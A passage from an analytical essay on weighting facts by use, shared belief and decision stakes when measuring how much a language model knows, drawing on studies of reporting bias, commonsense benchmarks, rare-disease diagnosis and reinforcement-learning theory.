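Early results were mixed. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that models judged the plausibility of common but unspoken actions and properties better than the raw text would suggest, but overestimated the plausibility of very rare ones, which made the existing bias worse. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) likewise argues that people's attention to newsworthy events makes it harder for a model to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

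Colour became a standard test case because people see that bananas are yellow and seldom need to mention it. Researchers first needed a source other than text for the true colours. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) points out that an earlier study took its correct answers from word pairs in Wikipedia, which have the same reporting bias as the models. The newer paper's dataset, CoDa, uses people's answers instead. Smaller models such as GPT-2 had repeatedly amplified the bias. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, on the typical colours of objects. The results suggested that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias from text alone.

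People who depend on language for such facts can have similar gaps. *Event knowledge in large language models* cites research on blind people, whose beliefs about animals' colours are consistent with the poor information about colour in sighted people's speech.

### Memory and the odds of needing something

Human memory might supply need weights if text can't. In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), the psychologists John Anderson and Lael Schooler proposed that people can most easily retrieve the memories they are most likely to need. On their account, each memory has a need probability p, the chance that the person will need it now. Considering a memory takes effort C, and retrieving the right one brings a gain G. Memory works through the candidates from the highest p downwards and stops when C is greater than pG, because the effort of considering the next candidate would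 exceed the expected gain. They note that the brain could do the equivalent in parallel.

To test this, they measured how the need for a piece of information depends on its past use in two years of *New York Times* headlines, recordings of what people say to children, and nearly five years of one author's e-mail. They assumed that a word in a headline requires the reader to remember what it refers to, and that a message requires its recipient to remember the sender. For each source, they compared how often an item appeared over 100 days (or 100 utterances) and how recently with whether it appeared in the 101st.

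Future use was proportional to past use. A word that had appeared in headlines on half of the previous 100 days had about a 50% chance of appearing the next day. The corresponding figure was 38% for speech to children and 45% for e-mail senders. The odds that an item would appear again, p / (1 − p), fell as a power of the time since it last appeared, with exponents of 0.73 for headlines, 0.77 for speech and 0.83 for e-mail. For headlines, each doubling of that time cut the odds by about 40%.

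Human forgetting has the same general shape. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much effort he saved when he relearned them after a delay. His savings fell as a power of time, with an exponent of 0.126. Anderson and Schooler's account requires only that the curves have the same form, not the same exponent. They found further parallels, such as the way spaced repetitions outlast crammed ones, and concluded that memory has its structure because the environment has the same one, though they conceded that the match could be an accident. Anderson, Tweney and colleagues (1997), a group led by a different Anderson, later tested the idea by experiment and reported that need probability affects retention.

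One could argue that if people retain what they are likely to need, the human world model is already weighted by need, and a tester could take the weights from what people remember most easily.

Anderson and Schooler's three sources all record what people wrote or said, so they don't show how often people use knowledge without stating it. Headlines have an especially strong reporting bias. "Challenger" and "Qaddafi" appear in Anderson and Schooler's chart of word use, but headlines don't mention that floors support people's weight. Memory may be well tuned to how often things come up in language, but that wouldn't measure the unstated uses that need weights are supposed to capture. Anderson and Schooler would have preferred to follow people around and record every demand on their memory, but considered this technically infeasible.

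Forgetting something also doesn't show that it was unimportant. The stopping rule depends on the gain as well as the probability. Suppose that considering a memory takes 1 unit of effort and that a successful retrieval normally gains 30. Memories with a need probability below 1 in 30 are then not worth considering. A guest's nut allergy might have a probability of 1 in 1,000 on a given evening but a gain of 10,000, so pG is 10, well above the 1 unit of effort. A memory system that ranked items by probability alone would stop searching before it reached the allergy. People do forget allergies and what they learned in first-aid courses, but nobody concludes that the knowledge was worthless.

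People also forget things they still use. Someone may call a sister every day without knowing her number, because the phone stores it. Forgotten items may also still be partly stored in memory. According to the curve fitted to Ebbinghaus's data, relearning lists he could no longer recite took about 21% less work after 31 days than learning them the first time. Ease of recall therefore only partly reflects need and is a poor guide to what a person has stored, and the same is true of language models.

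### Beliefs that many people share

A more direct method is to ask people what they believe and weight each item in proportion to the share of people who believe it. Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts developed a measure of common sense in 2024 that could supply such weights. *Commonsensicality*, an article from their laboratory, CSSLab, reports that 2,046 people each rated 50 claims from a pool of 4,407. They said whether they agreed with each claim and whether they thought most other people would.

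The second question matters because common sense has to be mutual. People can build on a shared belief only if they know that others share it. A claim scores highly if raters agree about it and expect that agreement. For the claim that running a country requires experience, 19 of 22 raters agreed and 3 disagreed, which gives a consensus score of 73% (the difference of 16 divided by 22). 21 of the 22 correctly predicted the majority view, an awareness score of 95%. The claim's "commonsensicality" is the geometric mean of the two scores, 83%.

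Plainly worded, factual claims about the physical world scored highest. Whiting and Watts also looked for groups of people who agree on a whole set of claims, and found that most of these groups either were small or agreed on only a few claims. People may share most of their beliefs with the majority, but the exceptions differ from person to person.

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, put the same questions to 35 models. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, outscored 64.5% of the people, and 25 models fell below the human median. Small, older models such as Flan-T5-XXL did about as well as GPT-4. Nguyen and colleagues also used each model's probability of answering "yes" to simulate a population of respondents, then compared which claims were common sense in the simulated and real populations. The correlation was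 at most 0.43, and 0.13 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.60 between two random halves of the human raters.

These results are weak evidence that models lack everyday knowledge. Most of the 35 models are now old, and 2,805 of the 4,407 claims are opinions, including aphorisms such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Nearly half of the human raters rejected this aphorism, so a model that rejects it isn't necessarily missing any knowledge. Almost all the models scored higher on facts and on claims about the physical world. The simulated populations also did worse because many models put nearly all of their probability on one answer, which makes a divided public look unanimous.

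Asking a model what most people believe is more useful for measuring coverage than asking for its own view, because what most people believe is a fact about the world. It also deals with the main objection to these weights, that they count popular mistakes heavily, because a model can correctly predict that most people believe something false without believing it.

### Widely known or often needed

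The share of people who hold a belief still isn't a need weight, because it leaves out how often each person uses the belief. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, ten of whom are nurses.

| Item | People who know it | Uses per person per year | Total uses per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dropped cup falls | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000,000 |
| How to convert a prescribed dose to millilitres | 10 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
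| The Pope leads the Catholic Church | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 |

The fact about the Pope counts 100 times as much as the dose conversion when weighted by the number of people who know it, but a twentieth as much when weighted by need. Surveys like Whiting and Watts's can estimate how many people know a fact. Measuring need would take something like a diary study, and people are bad at reporting habits they never think about.

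Text offers some help here if one looks for clues about how often things happen instead of counting mentions. Gordon and Schubert (2012) used simple textual patterns to estimate how often people do everyday things like eat a sandwich, go to sleep or get married. For example, a complaint like "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep at least once a day. A tester could use these frequencies to estimate how often people rely on what they know about beds or sandwiches. The tester would still have to guess which facts each event involves, because eating a single sandwich involves hundreds of expectations about bread, knives and hunger.

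The strongest objection to need weights, even with perfect data, is that people rely so heavily on a few basic expectations that these would outweigh everything else. In the first table of this section, the falling cup alone has 77% of the weight. Any model that can hold a conversation probably knows nearly all of these expectations, so all such models would score close to 100% and the measure would not distinguish a good model from a mediocre one. The result would also depend on whether falling cups, plates and keys count as three items or one general rule. Need weights are much more useful for checking that a model isn't missing anything basic than for ranking models that pass the check.

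### A list of everyday domains

Such a check requires an inventory of basic knowledge. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge*, drew one up, known as EWoK, from research on what human minds handle with dedicated machinery, much of it present in infants before they speak. It has eleven domains:

- social interactions, social properties and social relations
- physical interactions, physical dynamics and physical relations
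- material dynamics and material properties
- agent properties, such as what a person prefers
- quantitative properties
- spatial relations

Each item has two contexts and two conclusions, and each conclusion fits only one context. For example, if a piano is in front of Ali and Ali turns left, the piano is on Ali's right, but if Ali turns right, it is on Ali's left. A model can't succeed by picking the more common conclusion, because both are equally ordinary. Another item contrasts a dropped object, which moves toward the ground, with a lifted one.

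The best of the 20 open models that Ivanova and colleagues tested scored 80%, against 95% for people and 50% for guessing. Models did best on social interactions, averaging 86%, and worst on spatial relations, averaging 62% where people scored 96%. These models had at most 70 billion parameters and are now of historical interest only, but the list of domains is still a good starting point for an inventory.

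EWoK doesn't weight its domains by need. Agent properties make up about a quarter of the items and physical dynamics under 2%, because the templates produced more items for some domains than for others. EWoK's human raters also made some mistakes that a belief-weighted measure would have counted as knowledge. Many found it plausible that a bakery north of someone is south of them after they turn around.

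### What models get wrong now

By 2026 the best models were close to people on written tests of everyday reasoning. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and verbal tricks. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. SimpleBench's makers have since crossed out the statement on its website that people outperformed every model tested.

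*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of easy questions. The Google researchers wrote 544 prompts, some with images, that most people can answer without special knowledge. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants.

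Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every try and every variant in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Given four attempts, all five could solve every family, so their failures came from inconsistency rather than missing abilities. Weaker models were far less consistent, and one of the 18 had an 80-point gap between what it could do at best and what it did every time.

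Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent answers all right only 89% of the time. But the stricter figure is more relevant for knowledge people use constantly, because someone who relied on an expectation thousands of times a year would notice even a 3% failure rate.

The questions are easy for people but are not a representative sample of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. As with SimpleQA, this selection lowers the scores. They also required that a failure be shocking, and based their categories partly on widely shared social media posts about AI mistakes. People share such posts because the mistakes are surprising, so the exam has its own reporting bias.

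The test also doesn't mainly measure unstated knowledge. Only 16 of the 544 prompts cover common sense and physical reasoning, so a model could fail all of them and lose only about three percentage points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with errors on text. A wrong count of steaming mugs may therefore come from misreading the image, not from lacking the knowledge that hot coffee steams.

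Other visual tests also show that seeing is now the weak point, although some of their figures are already out of date. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), published in July, three people averaged 96.1% on tasks such as counting connected shapes, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that 16% of its 2,876 items were too hard for all eight models tested before GPT-6 Astra was added.

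*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) comes closest to separating errors in perception from gaps in knowledge. It sorted 8,573 failed attempts at intuitive questions about images by cause. Perception accounted for 53% and abstract reasoning for 5%. Another 41% were failures to infer something that the image implies but doesn't show, such as how many objects are hidden from view. When the question was whether someone could use or reach an object, most failures came from misjudging size and fit. People make that judgement every time they reach for a shelf or put a lid on a pan, but a text-only test would hardly measure it.

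## Weighting facts by the decisions that depend on them

Need weights ignore what happens when people don't have a fact they rely on. Someone who gets a film's release year wrong may lose a bet, while someone who doesn't know that two drugs interact may die. A stakes weight multiplies the probability that a decision turns on a fact by the loss people can expect if they decide without it:

w(i) = P(a decision turns on i) × L(i)

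With these weights, each point of coverage represents the same amount of expected loss avoided. A hospital choosing a model to advise its staff cares more about how much loss the model would avoid than about how many questions it can answer.

### The value of information

The stakes weight comes from decision analysis, where the value of information is the benefit of learning an uncertain outcome before making a decision. For a risk-neutral decision-maker, analysts usually measure this benefit as an expected gain in money, according to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*.

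Suppose a doctor can prescribe drug A or drug B. Drug A causes a loss of 100 units if it interacts with something the patient already takes, and no loss otherwise. Drug B never interacts but works less well, so it always causes a loss of 5 units. The doctor thinks there is a 2% chance of an interaction. Drug A then has an expected loss of 2 units, so the doctor prescribes it. If the doctor could find out first, they would prescribe B in the 2% of cases with an interaction and A in the rest, for an expected loss of 0.1 units. The information is therefore worth 1.9 units. If an interaction caused a loss of only 4 units, the doctor would prescribe A either way and the information would be worth nothing.

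A tester who draws up an inventory already knows whether the drugs interact, so the tester doesn't need to average over both possibilities. If they do interact, a doctor without this fact prescribes A and loses 100 units instead of 5, so L is 95. If they don't, the doctor would have prescribed A anyway, and the fact has no weight. This helps with the problem of negative facts, because the many pairs of drugs that don't interact get weight only where somebody would otherwise assume that they do.

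Stakes can reverse the order that demand gives, as in this invented comparison:

| Item | How often a conversation needs it | Loss if it is missing | Expected loss per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous drug interaction | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| A piece of film trivia | 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Weighting by demand makes the film trivia count 1,000 times as much as the drug interaction, and weighting by stakes reverses that ratio.

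The same can happen to whole bands of facts. The hypothetical model introduced at the start covered about 21% of its inventory by count and 88% by use. Suppose the head, torso and tail account for 20%, 30% and 50% of the stakes.

| Band | Share the model knows | Share of all use | Share of all stakes | Stakes the model covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 99% | 60% | 20% | 19.8% |
| Torso | 90% | 30% | 30% | 27.0% |
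| Tail | 20% | 10% | 50% | 10.0% |
| All | 20.7% | 100% | 100% | 56.8% |

Coverage weighted by stakes is about 57%. Learning another 2 million tail facts would raise it by ten points, and forgetting 500 head facts would lower it by ten. Under weighting by use, the same learning would raise coverage by two points and the same forgetting would lower it by 30. A developer who switched to stakes would therefore have much more reason to work on the tail.

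These shares imply that a missing tail fact does 15 times as much harm per use as a missing head fact. That may be true in medicine, where any doctor will notice a mistake about a common drug but few could correct one about a rare drug. It is certainly false for the millions of little-known titles in a film database, so rarity alone doesn't justify a large stakes weight.

### Many diseases, few patients each

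Rare diseases are a part of the tail where the stakes are clearly high. Orphanet, a reference database maintained by a network of 37 countries, lists 6,172 of them. *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases* (Nguengang Wakap, Lambert et al., 2019) used Orphanet to estimate that 3.5% to 5.9% of the world's population, or 263 to 446 million people, has a rare disease at any time. None of the diseases in the analysis affects more than five people in 10,000. A tester who dropped each disease because so few people have it would ignore hundreds of millions of patients.

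However, these patients are concentrated in a small number of diseases. Of the 3,585 diseases with usable data, 84.5% affect fewer than one person in a million. About four fifths of the patients have one of just 149 diseases, and more than 98% have one of 390. A model that knew only those 390 would cover nearly all the patients while knowing 11% of the diseases.

*The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet* estimates that the 404 most common rare diseases have about 2.97 million patients in the country, or 7,400 each. The 3,135 diseases that affect at most one person in a million have 11,743 patients in total, fewer than four each. Missing one of these rarest diseases would have to do about 2,000 times as much harm per patient to matter as much as missing one of the more common ones. The true ratio is probably lower, because the numbers for the rarest diseases come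 mostly from published case reports, which leave out patients no doctor has diagnosed or written about, but the undercount would have to be enormous to make up the difference.

The case for knowing the rarest diseases therefore depends on how much each patient loses without a diagnosis. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that patients with rare diseases wait four to eight years for a diagnosis on average. If a treatment exists, a patient may lose the chance to benefit from it in that time. Many rare diseases have no cure, so diagnosing them changes fewer decisions and the diagnosis is worth less as information.

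A diagnosis that changes no decision may still matter to the patient. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes Kyra, whose muscles began to weaken when she was nine and who got a diagnosis about a week before she turned 28. Doctors know little about the long-term course of her disease, but the diagnosis brought her some closure. A tester has to decide whether to count closure, which would get no weight under a strict rule that facts have value only when they change decisions.

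### How well models diagnose rare diseases

The results depend heavily on which diseases a test includes. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues combined 15 studies, most of which used versions of GPT-4, and found that the systems ranked the right diagnosis first in 43.3% of cases. The figure was 52.0% on RareBench, where 29% of the diseases affect fewer than one person in a million, and 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store, where 53% are that rare. But prevalence can't explain all the differences between tests. A third test has almost the same share of these very rare diseases as RareBench, yet the best models without extra tools scored 16% to 20% on it, compared with 32% to 46% on RareBench. Nguyen and colleagues also rated every result at high risk of bias, usually because the models might have seen the cases in training.

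Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, made a more direct comparison by dividing patients in the Phenopacket Store according to how common their diseases are. Eight open models small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers ranked the right diagnosis first for about 40% of patients with the more common diseases. For patients with diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000, none of the eight exceeded 4.6%. The far larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 22.4% on this rarer group when it reasoned before answering.

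The size of this drop depends on the weights. Accuracy falls at least eightfold for the small models when every patient counts equally, and by a factor of two to six when every disease does. The gap between common and rare diseases hardly changed when Jiang and colleagues compared ones that came up equally often in text. This suggests that prevalence isn't just a stand-in for frequency in text, although they had too few matched pairs to be sure.

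Models diagnose patients more accurately when given more information about them. *RareLens* (2026) tested models on 8,567 cases. GPT-5 ranked the right diagnosis first in 57.1% of cases with the information from the first visit and in 81.0% after follow-up. A system that combined several models' suggestions reached 65.5% and 88.4%.

Specialised software has sometimes done better than language models at diagnosis. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, compared seven models with Exomiser, a program that many diagnostic laboratories use. Exomiser put the right diagnosis first in 35.5% of 5,213 cases, compared with 23.6% for the best model, o1-preview. But o1-preview dates from 2024, so this comparison is a poor guide to current models.

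All of these tests count a missed diagnosis the same whether or not doctors could have treated the disease. They still reflect the stakes better than a list of facts does, because they test whether the model's knowledge is good enough for a decision.

In *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases*, Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, for the symptoms and genes of 10,892 diseases. For every model, the median overlap with human experts' symptom lists was below 0.10, where 1 would mean identical lists. Yet LIRICAL, a program that ranks possible diseases from a patient's symptoms, did almost as well with the models' lists as with the experts'. Counting symptoms would thus have shown a large gap in knowledge that made little difference to this task. However, the comparison included only diseases for which the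 models had supplied symptoms, so it doesn't show what happens when a model knows nothing about a disease.

### Errors and admitted gaps

The coverage formula gives a model no credit for an item it doesn't know, whether the model admits this or states something false, but the consequences can be very different. Suppose a model that doesn't know about the drug interaction sends the user to a pharmacist, and the delay causes a loss of 100 units. A model that wrongly calls the combination safe causes the full loss of 10,000.

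A stakes measure can handle this by adding up the losses from what a model actually does, instead of counting what it knows. This also determines when a model should answer. If an error costs E, declining costs D, and the model has a probability q of being right, answering has an expected loss of (1 − q) × E. The model should answer only if this is less than D, which means that

q > 1 − D / E

The model should answer the drug-interaction question only if its confidence is above 99%. For the film trivia, where the loss is 0.01 for an error and perhaps 0.005 for a non-answer, confidence above 50% is enough. *AA-Omniscience* scores answers so that a wrong one cancels out a right one, which in effect sets the threshold at 50% for every question. That threshold suits film trivia but is much too low for drug interactions.

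A confidence threshold helps only if the model has enough right answers to select. If a system is right in a fraction p of all cases and answers a fraction c of them, its accuracy on the cases it answers can't be higher than p / c (or 100%, if that is lower). Jiang and colleagues apply this limit to the small models that diagnosed at most 4.6% of the rarer diseases correctly. If such a model answered only the tenth of cases where it was most confident, it would be right at most 46% of the time, even if it was always more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Suppose a wrong diagnosis is four times as bad as referring the patient to a specialist. The system should then answer only when it is more than 75% sure. No adjustment to the small models' confidence could make them that accurate on a tenth of the cases.

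The models' stated confidence was also far too high on the rarer diseases, so a doctor could not have used it to spot likely errors. OpenAI had better results with o3 Deep Research, a model that can search the scientific literature. On cases that doctors had already solved, its confidence score averaged 85.6 out of 100 when it was consistently right and 42.1 when it was wrong or gave no answer. The scores helped experts decide which suggestions to check first, although they weren't true probabilities.

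A model can also do harm by declining to answer. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested AI systems on medical consultations and found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than doing nothing by this measure. Most of the severe errors were omissions, such as not recommending a test the patient needed. These omissions are worse than when a model admits it doesn't know, because the user gets no warning to look elsewhere.

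*IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from omissions separately from harm from false statements. False statements can score up to 3 and omissions up to 4, the score for a model that refuses to engage with the user's situation at all. A model can also score 3 for omission if it directs users to help they have said they can't get. This is a sensible rule for stakes in general, because an admitted gap in a model's knowledge does more harm when the user has no other source.

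### Facts that are useless alone

The value of knowing a fact often depends on which other facts are known, but weighted coverage gives each fact a fixed weight and adds the weights up. Suppose a patient is allergic to penicillin and a certain tablet contains it. A doctor who knows only one of these facts will prescribe the tablet. Knowing both prevents the harm, which we can put at 100 units.

The opposite happens when knowing either of two facts would be enough to avoid the harm. If the tablet made the patient ill last year and the patient's notes therefore carry a warning against it, knowing about either the illness or the warning would be enough.

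| | Value of one fact alone | Value of both facts | Value lost if someone who knows both forgets one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision needs both facts | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Either fact is enough | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The weights should add up to 100 in both cases, but no simple rule for setting them achieves this. Weighting each fact by the value it has alone gives a total of 0 in the first case and 200 in the second. Using the value lost by forgetting it instead gives 200 in the first case and 0 in the second.

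The usual fix is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. A fact's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when it is learned, taken over every possible order of learning the facts one at a time, so a fact that never adds anything gets zero. In the allergy example, the first fact learned adds nothing and the second adds 100. Each fact comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 50, and the two values sum to the 100 that the facts are worth together.

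Database researchers use the same method to measure how much each stored fact contributes to a query's answer. *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (2019) gives an example in which four of five facts each get a quarter of the credit and the fifth gets none.

The number of combinations doubles with every additional fact, so 30 facts have more than a billion. *From Database Repairs to Causality in Databases and Beyond* (2023) describes the exact calculation as intractable in general. However, *Computing the Shapley Value of Facts in Query Answering* (2021) proves that the problem reduces efficiently to computing how probable an answer is when the facts in the database are uncertain. Whenever that probability can be computed quickly, the Shapley values can be too. A tester could also average over a random sample of orders. But a database query defines what each combination of facts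 is worth, while somebody measuring a world model would first have to list the decisions and their losses.

Even perfect Shapley values don't show whether a fact prevents harm on its own or only together with another fact. In the table above, all four facts have a Shapley value of 50, although one fact alone prevents no harm in the first row and all of it in the second. Suppose an inventory has 100 pairs of facts like the allergy and the ingredient, where preventing harm requires both. One model's knowledge covers both facts in 50 pairs, and another's covers one fact in every pair. Both models have a weighted coverage of 50%, but the first prevents half of the harm and the second prevents none.

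A better solution is to make each decision an item and count it as covered only if the model decides correctly. Medical tests such as *First, do NOHARM* already do something like this by scoring whole cases. But a failed case doesn't show which fact was missing, and there are far more possible decisions than facts. Fixed weights per fact are still reasonable where the user normally supplies the other fact in a pair. A patient who asks about a tablet will often mention the allergy, and then the ingredient is worth the full 100 on its own.

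### Disputed losses and tiny probabilities

People disagree about how bad outcomes are, but researchers can avoid some of this disagreement by using broad categories. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians sorted bad medical advice into five World Health Organization classes, from no harm to death. When two clinicians disagreed, the study used the more severe rating.

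Sorting outcomes into classes is easier than assigning each a numerical loss, but weighting requires numbers. *IatroBench* gives emergencies a weight of 4.0 and cases where caution is the right answer a weight of 1.0. A range of four to one may be adequate within a medical test, but it would be far too narrow for a general inventory. If the drug interaction had a loss of 4 and the film trivia a loss of 1, the trivia would still get 250 times as much weight, because people ask for it so much more often.

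Some comparisons hold even when people disagree widely about the losses. The original loss for the interaction would have to be a thousand times too high for the film trivia to matter as much. Overall coverage is much more sensitive. Doubling the losses for all tail facts in the three-band example lowers coverage by stakes from 57% to 45%, and halving them raises it to 69%. Evaluators should therefore publish the range and the losses that produce each end of it.

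Attitudes to risk add to the disagreement. The expected loss is the same for a certain loss of one unit and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 10,000, although many people would pay more to avoid the second. Analysts can allow for this by instead measuring the expected gain in utility or the most that someone would pay for the information. The results in *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* are a reason not to use expected utility gains to compare information from different decisions when attitudes to risk matter. A stakes-weighted inventory makes such comparisons.

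Very unlikely disasters cause a more serious problem. Suppose someone argues that one conversation in a trillion will depend on a fact that prevents a loss of 10¹⁵ units. The expected loss from not knowing that fact is 1,000 units per conversation, 10,000 times that of the drug interaction. This one fact would determine almost the entire score, even though nobody can tell whether the probability is one in a trillion or one in a quadrillion.

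Probabilities of disaster are usually guesses, and a measure of what a model knows shouldn't depend mainly on a guess. If the probability is sound, the disaster fact arguably deserves its weight, since preventing a disaster matters more than getting ordinary advice right. Capping the losses doesn't help much, because the result then depends on where the cap is set. With a cap of 10,000 units, for example, the disaster fact would have less weight than the film trivia. It is better to leave such facts out of the average and report them in a separate list, where a model should get every one right.

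### What a planner has to know

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards how to act, has a precise version of the idea that knowledge matters only through the decisions it affects. Some of these agents plan with a learned model of their environment, which has limited capacity and so can't capture everything. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what such a model has to capture.

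Planning uses policies and value functions. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action A in each state s, and a function v gives each state a number, such as the reward an agent can expect from there on. A model predicts the immediate reward r and the next state S′. The Bellman operator combines them into an updated estimate of how good each state is:

T_π[v](s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

Here E is the average over the possible actions and next states, and γ is a number below one that discounts later rewards. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if and only if they give the same T_π[v] for every policy π and every function v in those sets, even if they differ in other ways.

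The set of models that are value equivalent to the true environment shrinks as policies and functions are added. With all possible policies and functions, only a perfect model is left, or none if the agent can't represent a perfect one. Grimm and colleagues also limit how much freedom can remain at each stage. In an environment with ten states and two actions, the table of transition probabilities has 180 free numbers. Requiring the right results for two independent policies and five independent functions leaves at most 100 of them free, and requiring them for the same two policies and ten independent functions leaves none.

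*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) later relaxed this idea, requiring only that the model give the correct long-run value of each policy. Even when the set contains every policy, many different models can meet this requirement, and the best plan in any of them is also the best plan in the real environment. For example, if a courier earns money only by delivering parcels, the courier's model can be completely wrong about the colours of the doors along the route without making the plan any worse.

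This result holds for one fixed reward. If the courier's employer started paying for photographs of red doors, a model that was wrong about colours would no longer be good enough. A general-purpose language model has a similar problem, because its users want different things.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents with many goals. Their environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which state it is in, every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals to reach in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent always acts the same way in the same situation, and on every goal its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who knows how this agent acts can work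 out an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

for any n above 1. An agent that is good at long sequences of goals must therefore contain an accurate model of its environment, however it was trained. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully see.

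The formula allows an agent to be ignorant of rare events. For an agent that achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals with up to 101 steps, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points for an event with a probability of 50%, and at most 1.5 points for an event with a probability of 1%. The second limit is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could act as if the event never happened. To guarantee an error below half a point for this event, the agent would have to handle goals with more than 880 steps. Richens and colleagues note that agents need not learn some unlikely transitions. They also prove that an agent that only pursues goals it can reach in a single step need not contain any model.

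The two results are compatible because Grimm and colleagues consider an agent with a single reward to maximise, which can ignore a lot, while Richens and colleagues consider an agent that must do well on every goal, which can ignore very little. Weighting by stakes falls between these extremes because it counts many goals, but not equally. A model could fail at every goal that involves some obscure state and lose almost nothing from its stakes-weighted score, if hardly anyone has such a goal and failure does little harm. Both results support stakes weights only by analogy, because neither is about facts such as birthplaces or drug ingredients.

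### Decisions nobody has foreseen

Weighting facts by the decisions that depend on them requires a list of those decisions, and nobody knows all the decisions people will face. This is a smaller problem for a system with a narrow purpose. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its intended purpose. A hospital pharmacy can probably list most of the decisions its staff will face, but the makers of a general chatbot can't do the same for their users.

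MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, illustrates the risk of a model learning only what serves its current plans. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), its training checks its predictions of the reward, the value and the choice of action, but not of the next state. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that the learned model struggled to predict the value of unfamiliar policies. Even for MuZero's own policy, its errors grew quickly as it looked further ahead. A language model whose developers kept only the facts that matter to today's known decisions could have similar trouble with new decisions.

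Discoveries can also make old facts valuable. OpenAI describes research that revisited the cases of 376 patients that specialists had been unable to solve. Using leads from o3 Deep Research, physicians diagnosed 18 of the patients. In some cases of this kind, a laboratory sequences a child's genome before anyone has linked the relevant gene to a disease. The child's variant is useless for diagnosis until someone discovers the link, and may then settle the diagnosis. However, doctors elsewhere had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses, which were missing from the researchers' records.

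A tester can prepare for such surprises by estimating stakes for broad kinds of facts, such as drug interactions or building regulations, instead of for each known decision. Another option is to spread a small part of the total weight equally over all the facts in the inventory. In the three-band example, spreading 10% of the weight equally and assigning the other 90% by stakes lowers coverage from 57% to 53%. The 10% is arbitrary, but it ensures that a developer who lets a model lose facts with no known use will see the score drop at least slightly.

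## How the choice of weights changes the result

The choice of weights affects a model's coverage only if the model knows heavily weighted facts better or worse than lightly weighted ones. A model that had learned a random fifth of all facts would have an average coverage of 20%, whether the facts were weighted equally or by demand, need or stakes. Real models know popular facts better than obscure ones, so the choice of weights matters. A short formula gives the size of the effect.

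### The covariance rule

In an inventory of N facts, w is again a fact's weight, and k is 1 if the model knows the fact and 0 if it doesn't. The averages of w and k over all the facts are w̄ and k̄, so k̄ is the item-count coverage. Dividing the top and bottom of the coverage formula by N shows that weighted coverage C is the average of w × k, divided by w̄.

The covariance of w and k measures how far they rise and fall together. It equals the average of w × k minus w̄ × k̄. Subtracting k̄ from C therefore gives

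C − k̄ = Cov(w, k) / w̄

Suppose people ask for four facts 5, 3, 1 and 1 times a day, and each fact is weighted by its daily requests. A model that knows two of them has an item-count coverage of 50%, but its weighted coverage ranges from 20% to 80%, depending on which two it knows.

| Weights of the facts the model knows | Covariance | Covariance / average weight | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
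| 5 and 3 | 0.75 | +30 points | 80% |
| 3 and 1 | −0.25 | −10 points | 40% |
| 1 and 1 | −0.75 | −30 points | 20% |

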